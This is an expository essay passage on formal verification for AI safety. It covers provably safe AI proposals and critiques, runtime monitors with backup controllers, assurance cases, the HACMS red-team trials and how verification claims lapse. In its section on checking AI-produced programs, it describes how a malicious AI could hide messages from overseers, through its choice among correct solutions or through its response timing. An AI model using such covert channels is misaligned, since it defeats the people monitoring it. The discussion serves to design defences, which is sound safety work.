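Suppose a sequence codes for ten proteins and the model contains 5,000 human proteins. If each of the 50,000 pairs has at most a 10⁻⁸ probability of allowing entry, the probability that any pair does is at most the sum of these limits, 0.0005, even if the pairs are not independent.

The model covers only a tiny patch of cell surface, which is far simpler than a human body. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too. Ammann accepts this drawback and says the full scheme is too hard for current technology. Even if the scheme worked, the certificate would cover only entry into cells. The specification that Dalrymple and colleagues describe also excludes sequences that could be used to produce toxic chemicals, and checking for those would need a different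 model.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to build artificial general intelligence that people can be sure of controlling. They want graphics processors that run only programs that have a safety proof, and similar restrictions on drones, DNA machines and chip factories. Tamper-resistant hardware would check the proofs. People would write the requirements with help from AI, and AI would write the programs and proofs.

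They expect that most of these programs will not be neural networks. Networks are good at learning, but once a network has learned something, researchers could extract it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. This would require far more powerful mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers.

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue for "only". The theorem says that if a statement is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way.

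A physical machine can have a property that can't be proved from the axioms describing it. If a property has no proof, it fails in some structure that satisfies the axioms, but that structure need not be the real machine. For example, if the axioms don't say whether memory cells can flip by themselves, nobody can prove that a program keeps its data, although it will on a machine whose cells never flip. Adding an axiom that the cells never flip makes the proof possible, but only measurements can show that the axiom is true. For a fixed computer with finitely many states, every true safety property does have a proof, but the proof may just list all the states, and one megabyte of memory has 2⁸³⁸⁸⁶⁰⁸ of them.

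Tegmark and Omohundro's practical warning is stronger than the logical argument. An attacker needs only one flaw, and tests cannot show that there are none. They also point out that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem in a consistent logic. Some programs that check proofs can still accept a false one, however, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed in 2026. They mention a Metamath checker written in only 300 lines of Python, which is at least much easier to inspect than Lean's kernel.

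### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, while AI threats involve the physical world, which can be modeled only approximately. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its landing software was free of certain faults, but had proved nothing about the landing itself. Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Removing every software fault would therefore have reduced the failure rate from roughly 50% to about 40%.

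Ammann's main reply is that an approximate model can still support a valid proof if it is conservative, meaning that it includes everything that could really happen and perhaps much that could not. Such a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is imprecise but may be enough for the proof.

The difficulty is to make a conservative model that still permits useful actions. Suppose a self-driving car must never hit a pedestrian, and its model allows anyone near the road to step out at up to 3 metres per second. The car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, without delay. A pedestrian standing two metres from its path could be in front of it after two-thirds of a second. At speed v, the car must either have passed by then or be able to stop in time, so its stopping distance cannot exceed the distance it covers in two-thirds of a second:

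```
v² / 14  ≤  (2/3) v
v        ≤  9.3 metres per second, or about 34 km/h
```

The rule limits the car to 17 km/h when a pedestrian is one metre away, so a car that obeyed it would drive very slowly on every busy street. The engineers could assume that people standing still usually stay where they are, but then the proof would no longer cover a person who steps into the road.

Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers modelled the contact between the ball and the soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. This shows that a simplified model can be useful, but it is weak evidence for guarantees because, as Ammann acknowledges, no one had proved a limit on the simplification's error.

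Dickson also objects that nobody can measure the starting state of the world in enough detail. He thinks predicting how a virus affects a person would require simulating the whole body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need roughly a million times as much.

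Ammann answers that only exact predictions need complete data. A proof that covers every starting state within a given range needs only evidence that the real state is in that range. This works well for the temperature of a tank, where a thermometer can provide the evidence. It works less well for the human body, because researchers may not know which quantities matter. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that researchers cannot get from physics alone.

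Another problem is telling whether a proof applies to a particular machine. The machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and a customer who uses an AI service over the internet can't inspect it. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspections. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a specific system, but agrees that the hardware must also be trustworthy. The TEE.fail attack defeated a scheme of this kind.

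Dickson also doubts that AI will make the modelling much easier before the dangers arrive. He writes that AI is getting better at proofs, but that the hardest problems are in the models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find surprising consequences of it, while human experts check the result. AI-written specifications for short programs frequently contain errors, which suggests that this checking will take a lot of work.

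### Runtime monitoring and backup controllers

The replies rely on a second safeguard for cases where the model is wrong. A runtime monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens. If they differ, it hands control to a simpler, more cautious backup. The backup matters because some systems, such as a moving car, can't safely be switched off.

Ammann describes a design in which nobody has to prove that the AI controller itself is safe. The proof shows only that the backup can still take over in time. Suppose an AI system heats a tank that must never exceed 100 degrees. In the model, the temperature rises by at most 4 degrees a minute under AI control, and by at most 6 more degrees in total after the backup switches off the heater:

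```
highest temperature from which the backup can recover:        100 − 6 = 94
highest temperature at which the AI may have another minute:   94 − 4 = 90
```

A small program checks the tank's temperature every minute and lets the AI continue only if the temperature is 90 degrees or less. The tank then stays within its limit indefinitely, whatever the AI does with the heater, even though each check covers only the next minute.

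Suppose the temperature can in fact rise by 5 degrees a minute. If it first rises that fast at 70 degrees, the monitor detects the error and the backup has plenty of time to work. If it first does so at 90, the tank reaches 95 before the monitor reacts, and the remaining heat could take it to 101. Monitoring therefore helps most when the model's errors appear well before they cause harm.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word "guarantee"

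In a comment on Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. Ammann uses "guarantee" differently, to mean one that holds relative to a model, so monitoring the model makes sense.

The same difference explains much of the dispute with Dickson. Both sides accept that a proof is about a model of the physical world, but Dickson thinks most advocates are promising proofs of a 0% failure rate in the world itself. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach doesn't rely on a 0% failure rate, because a specification can include probabilities of harm.

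Dickson had some reason for his stronger reading, because Tegmark and Omohundro had written that AI tools for biochemistry would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had meant something simpler, a machine that makes only sequences from an approved list. A biosafety board could draw up the list, and the proof would show that nobody can bypass it. This goal is much more realistic, but it relies on the board rather than the proof to determine which sequences are safe. Another participant in the discussion, who works on such proofs, thought "guaranteed" was a misnomer if the proofs were only one of several layers of defence.

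The factual disagreement is about whether people can build conservative models that are both correct and precise enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds finds the claim "risible". Ammann thinks it is realistic where the science is well understood, as in power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Yet she says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. One reader asked how anyone could model that conservatively, and what share of economically valuable work such systems could still do if they were limited to tasks with formal proofs.

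Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied in early 2025 that the proposal was less than a year old and that the British research agency ARIA and others were funding projects to test it. The defender agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet. Dalrymple was at ARIA when he wrote the 2024 paper. According to Ammann, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme includes funding for a modelling language that can represent both probabilities and quantities the model makes no prediction about. That language would make conservative models easier to write, but it would not show that any particular model is correct.

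### Three targets of proof

A "proof that an AI system is safe" could be about the learned network, the ordinary software around it, or something the network produces, such as a program or a plan.

#### The learned network

Certificates for image classifiers are proofs about a learned network, but each covers only inputs close to a given input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried to prove a lower limit on a network's overall accuracy. They used single-layer transformers trained to find the largest of K numbers.

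The obvious proof is to run the network on every possible list. If each number can take 64 values, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists of four numbers and more than 10¹⁸ lists of ten. Understanding the network can make the proof shorter. Suppose the network gives most weight to the largest number in a list and copies that number to its output. The proof can then consist of checking how the network weighs each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers and using the results to derive a limit that holds for all lists.

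*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and calculates a lower limit on the network's accuracy. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter limit, so the method can also test how faithful an explanation is.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter, but no explanation accounted for everything in the weights. The proof has to assume that everything left unexplained pushes the answer in the wrong direction, and these worst-case errors add up across the network. Even the more efficient proofs needed an amount of computation that grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's dimensions, so a network ten times as large in each dimension could need nearly a thousand times as much. The proofs were numerical calculations in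 ordinary machine-learning software, without a proof checker such as Lean's.

Some supporters of formal methods took this result as a reason to give up on proofs about large networks. Hatfield-Dodds says the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, are far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that proofs which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. That claim is too strong for ordinary image classifiers, as Murray's tests showed. But Ammann largely agrees that the weights are too large for these tools, and Omohundro doubts that proofs about transformers will be practical. Both want to check the network's outputs instead of proving anything about the network itself.

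#### The software around the network

A proof about ordinary software doesn't require a theory of what a neural network is doing. It can show that a login service never admits anyone without valid credentials, or that no command reaches a machine without passing a check. Such proofs can also help protect a network's weights from theft and make it harder for an AI system to escape its restrictions. Many of the methods already exist, as seL4 shows, and AI could make them much cheaper to use.

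Hatfield-Dodds supports this work but says it can't replace research on the safety of AI itself. He expects machine learning to remain better than hand-written software at many tasks, so people will still have to deal with the risks of learned systems. He also thinks relying on AI that only answers questions is unstable, because anyone can turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and automatically carrying out the answer. A verified gatekeeper between the AI and the machines it controls would still restrict that agent, but only on machines that have one.

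#### The programs and plans it produces

An untrusted AI system can supply a program and a proof that the program meets a human-written specification, and a small checker accepts the program only if the proof is valid. This method suits programs that compute an answer from their input, such as sorting programs. It is much harder to apply to programs that change files or send messages, because the specification must describe whatever those actions affect.

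A malicious AI could still hide a message in its choice among several correct solutions, conveying up to log₂ k bits if the specification allows k solutions. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give the answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Programming tasks rarely have unique solutions, since many different programs can sort the same list. One reader of Ammann's reply pointed out that the AI could also send information through the time it takes to answer.

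### Harm through permitted actions

Suppose an AI system decides which part of a city loses power when supply is 30 megawatts short. District A uses 40 megawatts, B uses 35 and C uses 30. The specification requires that supply meet the remaining demand, that no power line be overloaded, and that the system cut off as little demand as possible. The system cuts off C every evening for a week, and a resident there who depends on a breathing machine at home dies.

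| Target of the proof | What a proof could exclude | Why the death remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network | A small sensor error changes which district it chooses | It chooses C consistently |
| The software around it | An intruder without credentials, or the AI itself, bypasses the check on commands | The command to cut off C passes the check |
| The plan | The plan overloads a line or cuts off more than necessary | Cutting off C meets every requirement |

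None of the proofs would have prevented the death, but if their assumptions held, investigators could use them to rule out an overloaded line or a bypassed check and look at the specification instead.

The obvious fix is to forbid power cuts to homes with medical equipment, but the world model then has to include where those homes are, which is a small-scale version of Dickson's problem of initial conditions. If its list of these homes is a year old, a plan with a correct proof could still kill someone. A fully conservative model would assume that any home might contain a breathing machine, but then the system could never cut power to anyone, and the whole grid might fail.

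A better specification might limit each home's power cuts to two hours at a time and require several hours of supply between cuts. The system would have to rotate the cuts among the districts and sometimes cut off more than 30 megawatts. It would not need a list of patients, but the specification would assume that every breathing machine has a battery that lasts at least two hours and recharges before the next cut.

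## Stating and testing an assurance claim

An assurance claim is a statement to users or regulators of what they can rely on a system to do, with supporting evidence. That evidence can include a proof, and the rest comes from tests, audits and expert judgement. Someone has to decide how much confidence the combined evidence justifies.

### A bound on the probability of failure

A system can fail because one of the five conditions that connect a proof with a deployed system does not hold, or because of an ordinary error in the code that the proof is supposed to cover. Adding up the probabilities of these six faults gives an upper limit on the total, even if the faults are related. Here are some invented figures for the probability that a program contains a fault of each kind, in per cent:

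| Source of failure | Without a proof | With a proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The property is wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Code outside the proof has a fault | 3 | 3 |
| The checker accepts a false proof | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The model omits something relevant | 3 | 3 |
| An assumption fails in use | 2 | 2 |
| The code covered by the proof has an error | 10 | 0 |
| Upper limit on the total | 20.1 | 10.1 |

(Strictly, the first total should be 20.0, because the checker can't cause harm if nobody runs it.) The proof reduces the last source to zero because the covered code can now contain a harmful error only if one of the five conditions fails, and the table already includes those cases.

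In this example the proof halves the limit. Without it, the developers could have eliminated every other problem and still had a 10% risk. More work on the proof would achieve almost nothing, so they should now audit the unproved code and look for gaps in the model.

The table assumes that the proof leaves the first five rows unchanged, which may be wrong in either direction. Writing a specification often exposes misunderstandings, but Murray and van Oorschot point out that changing a system to enable a proof can also do damage. For example, seL4's developers introduced a new scheduler so they could prove that the kernel had no storage channels, but the scheduler may have created timing channels.

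Real figures are rarely available. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of similar houses, but there are few large verified systems and they differ greatly. To estimate the fourth row, you would have to know how often modellers overlook things that nobody has yet discovered. Formulas for combining such estimates also have a poor record. Graydon and Holloway (2016), at NASA, reviewed methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument and concluded that they needed more validation before being used for critical systems. According to Rushby (2017), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals and got implausible results from all of them by altering the proposers' own examples.

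### The probability of perfection

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, connected proofs with reliability through an idea of Bev Littlewood's, the probability that a program is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long people use it. A correct program only has to meet its specification, which may be wrong. The table's total is therefore an upper limit on the probability that the program is imperfect. Only imperfect software can fail, so this is also a crude limit on the probability of failure, as Rushby (2010) notes in *What Does V&V Achieve?*

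Such a figure can help assess the chance that a system never fails in its lifetime, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues mention in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*. A program that fails once in a million uses on average has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million uses. If assessors are 99% sure that a program is perfect, they can be at least 99% sure that it will never fail, no matter how often people use it.

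The other use is for systems with a backup. Littlewood had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, meaning situations that call for a shutdown. The backup is much simpler and does not depend on software.

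If two complex systems each fail once in 1,000 demands, an assessor can't conclude that they fail together only once in a million. Some demands are harder than others, so the two systems tend to fail on the same ones. Littlewood and Rushby show that the assessor can instead multiply the main system's probability of failure by the probability that the backup has any fault. Whether the backup has a fault does not vary from one demand to the next, so once the two probabilities are known, a failure of the main system on a particular demand is no evidence that the backup is faulty.

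In practice assessors don't know the probabilities, and a failure of the main system may lead them to suspect that its designers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that affect both systems:

```
P(both fail on a demand)  ≤  C + P(main system fails) × P(backup imperfect)
                          =  0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01
                          =  0.00002
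```

A proof about the backup would support a lower value for the last factor. They consider values from one in 100 to one in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing this probability. Better proofs also stop helping once the product of the two factors is much smaller than C. If both factors were one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but C would still be one in 100,000. British assessors commonly refuse to accept claims below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system.

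Zhao and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, repeat the objection that an assessor's beliefs about the two factors will not be independent. One way to avoid the problem is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor might be 95% sure that the main system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and 90% sure that the backup's probability of imperfection is at most one in 10,000. The doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% sure that both systems fail together at most once in 100 million demands.

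Murray and van Oorschot have a more basic objection. In security, perfection would require the model to match both the machine and every real attacker, and they doubt that anyone can quantify this without a lot of data. As with two proof checkers, the calculation also fails because an attacker can keep sending an input that defeats the main system. The limit then rises to the probability that the backup is imperfect, which is one in 100 in the example.

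Even a backup that works as specified may protect against the wrong hazard. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers had required, so a proof that it met those requirements could have been valid.

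### Why proof is worth having

The best argument for proof, which does not depend on numbers, is that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". Murray and van Oorschot quote this from an earlier paper and compare proof with fuzzing. Someone who fuzzes a program and finds no memory errors can rely on that result only by assuming that the program in use will never reach a state it did not reach during fuzzing. For any substantial program, this assumption is almost certainly false. A proof's assumptions can be true, and many are specific enough to check, such as the assumption that a server's memory has error correction switched on.

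The most realistic test of this approach was HACMS, a programme that the American military research agency DARPA started in 2012. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes trials with a small quadcopter and with Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots. A red team of professional attackers first had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle, and could disconnect the quadcopter's operator in mid-flight and take control.

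The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved three main properties:

- It is free of the memory errors that attackers commonly exploit.
- It ignores any message that is malformed or comes without valid credentials.
- The motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the vehicle.

The red team had another six weeks, again with the source code, and could not break in by radio. The third property does not cover jamming, which stops messages from arriving.

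In the next, harder trial, the seL4 kernel separated the critical software on the quadcopter's mission computer from an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera program. The attackers received full administrator rights in the Linux part. They destroyed the camera program during a flight but could not escape their partition or disrupt the flight. The helicopter passed the same security test. In a later flight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019), attacks through camera software and an infected USB stick compromised some of the helicopter's subsystems but did not affect its safe operation.

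The first trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security. The researchers gave it a new processor and operating system, rewrote much of its software in a language that prevents memory errors, and added checks on messages. A careful redesign without proofs might have survived six weeks too. The Linux trial is better evidence, because the attackers started inside the vehicle and only seL4's separation, a proved property, blocked them.

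The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded physical attacks. The trials also took place before researchers disclosed Spectre. The trials show that skilled people with full information could not find a way in through software within six weeks. Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, one of the companies involved, claimed more than this in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), saying there were proofs that the systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". The military was evidently impressed, since DARPA (2025) announced that the Air Force would use formal methods in its MQ-9 Reaper drone programme.

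Proof also takes a lot of work. seL4 took two person-years to design and write, and another eleven to prove correct. *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, by an employee of Galois, which does such proofs for clients, acknowledges that a client without a decent set of tests will usually gain more from writing some than from a proof. In the invented table, spending a month on tests that cut the 10% to 4% might well be a better first step than spending three years on a proof.

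### What evaluators require

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven assurance levels. The highest, EAL7, requires a formally verified design, according to Murray and van Oorschot. The developers describe the security policy and the main design in formal notation and prove that the two agree. They do not have to prove that the source code follows the design, so an EAL7 certificate gives weaker assurance about the code than seL4's proofs do. The certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration, and a document called the security target lists the threats and assumptions the evaluators considered.

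The DO-178C guidelines for aircraft software set objectives that depend on how serious a failure would be. Rushby's 2017 slides list 62 objectives at level C and 26 at level D. A supplement, DO-333, allows developers to meet some objectives with proofs instead of reviews and tests. Developers who use proofs must show that the method of proof is sound and justify every assumption, and they still have to test the software on the real hardware. Rushby notes that if the strictest level is convincing, the lower levels must be less convincing, but the guidelines give no measure of how much confidence is lost.

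Such standards mainly prescribe what evidence to collect. An assurance case adds an explicit argument for why that evidence is sufficient, as an introduction by the research institute SRI explains. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. Slides by the security company NCC Group (2024) give a standard definition of an assurance case, which requires a "convincing and valid argument that a system is adequately dependable" for a given use in a given environment.

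### A proof inside a safety case

An assurance case for a server's login system might look like this in outline:

```
Claim: nobody can log in over the network without a valid token

1. The login routine accepts only the correct token.    proof
2. Its running time does not reveal the token.          proof, measurements
3. The code around it passes on the right answer.       audit, fuzzing
4. Operators create and store tokens safely.            inspection
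5. There is no other way to log in.                     design review, attack trials
```

The proof is strong evidence for the first line and part of the second. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail even though the evidence is genuine. For example, a page for people who have lost their tokens might let in anyone who knows a user's date of birth. Both proofs would still be valid, but the fifth line and the overall claim would be false.

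AI researchers have begun to write safety cases for the most capable models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe from misuse for cyberattacks because it isn't capable enough to help. The paper reports that confidence in the argument was difficult to quantify, although trying to do so could improve the case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, it uses language models as a panel of experts who make estimates and revise them over several rounds. This may make the estimates more consistent, but similar models may overlook the same problem.

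A proof can contribute little to an inability argument, because nobody can specify formally what counts as helping with a cyberattack. The evidence has to come from tests, and people must repeat them whenever the model or its tools improve. Proofs are more useful for claims about the software around the model. A safety case for Guaranteed Safe AI would also need observations to show its world model is accurate.

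### From a label to a claim

Galois's proofs for LibCrypto, a cryptographic library from Amazon Web Services, come with a page of 30 or 40 caveats. Galois's article describes how such caveats tend to disappear, even if nobody is dishonest. The client's engineers simplify them for the chief technology officer, who passes on only the results, and the publicity department announces that the system has no bugs.

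The label "formally verified" includes no caveats. In the libcrux dispute, the documentation called a module fully verified although the build accepted its proofs without checking them. The table below expands the label into a full claim for a hypothetical login library and lists events that should void the claim.

| Item | What the claim states | What voids it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property | (a) The routine accepts a 16-byte guess only if it equals the token. (b) Its branches and memory addresses reveal nothing more about the token. | Users need something else, such as tokens that expire |
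| Version | Release 2.3, as machine code with a published fingerprint, for one named RISC-V processor | Any change to the code, including recompilation |
| Model | A published description of what each instruction does and reveals | The processor behaves differently |
| Assumptions | Memory changes only when a program writes to it; no other program can write to the library's memory; tokens are random | One of them stops being true |
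| Excluded channels | Power consumption, radiation, speculative execution, prefetchers that use stored values | Attackers gain access to one of them |
| Checker | A named version of Rocq, a list of axioms, and a record of a full run for this release | Someone finds a soundness bug, until a repaired version accepts the proof |
| Unproved parts | Network code, token storage, and the code that acts on the routine's answer | A fault or an untested change in any of them |

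Few people will read all this, so the library also needs a summary that states the main exclusions: "We have proved that the login routine in release 2.3 accepts only the correct token. The proof does not cover the network code or attackers who share the processor." Someone who repeats only the first sentence still mentions the routine and the release.

### Testing each item

To test the property, an outsider can write faulty routines and check that they fail verification. One routine might accept every guess, and another might compare only the first 15 bytes. A routine that rejects everything would pass, because the table uses "only if". The developers can close this gap in the specification by changing the wording to "if and only if".

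Anyone can check the version by computing the installed file's fingerprint and comparing it with the published one. Testers can check the model by running random instruction sequences on both the model and the real processor, and by timing the login routine with many different tokens.

Testers should try to violate the assumptions one at a time. Böhme describes how Bognar and colleagues did this with Sancus and VRASED, two designs for protected execution on small processors, both of which came with security proofs. They identified nine assumptions, such as that all components use the same key size, and showed how an attacker could exploit each of them. They also found seven things an attacker could do that the formal models did not include. A list of assumptions is a good place to start an attack, but testers also need time to look for what is missing from it.

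The excluded channels need a different kind of test, because the claim already allows for the possibility that they leak. Testers need to find out whether attackers can reach them. If the operator rents out space on the same machine, a tester can rent some and check whether programs from different customers ever share a processor core.

To test the checker, an independent tester should rerun every proof from a clean copy and compare the axioms with the list. They should also insert a false lemma into each module and confirm that the build fails. The false lemma test would have exposed the unchecked modules in libcrux and the fault in IronFleet's build tool that made a crashed prover look like a success. The unproved parts need fuzzing and review, especially where they handle the proved routine's result. For example, a tester can make the routine report an error and check that the surrounding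 code refuses the login.

### When a claim lapses

Software changes often, and Murray and van Oorschot say that changing one line can invalidate large amounts of formal reasoning. The Galois article mentions clients who report a serious bug months after a project, by which time they may have changed something the proof relied on. The developers can prevent some of this by having the build remove the label whenever the fingerprint changes and restore it only after the proofs have run again.

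A build cannot detect that an operator has moved the library to a different processor or started renting out the machine. Murray and van Oorschot observe that few people outside certification laboratories have an incentive to track such assumptions. A claim should therefore name a person responsible for each assumption and a date by which that person must reconfirm it.

If one condition fails, part of the claim may still hold. If the processor turns out to have a prefetcher like the one the GoFetch attack exploits, and attackers can run programs on the machine, users can no longer rely on the library to keep the token secret. The proof that the routine accepts only the correct token still applies, but an attacker may be able to learn that token.
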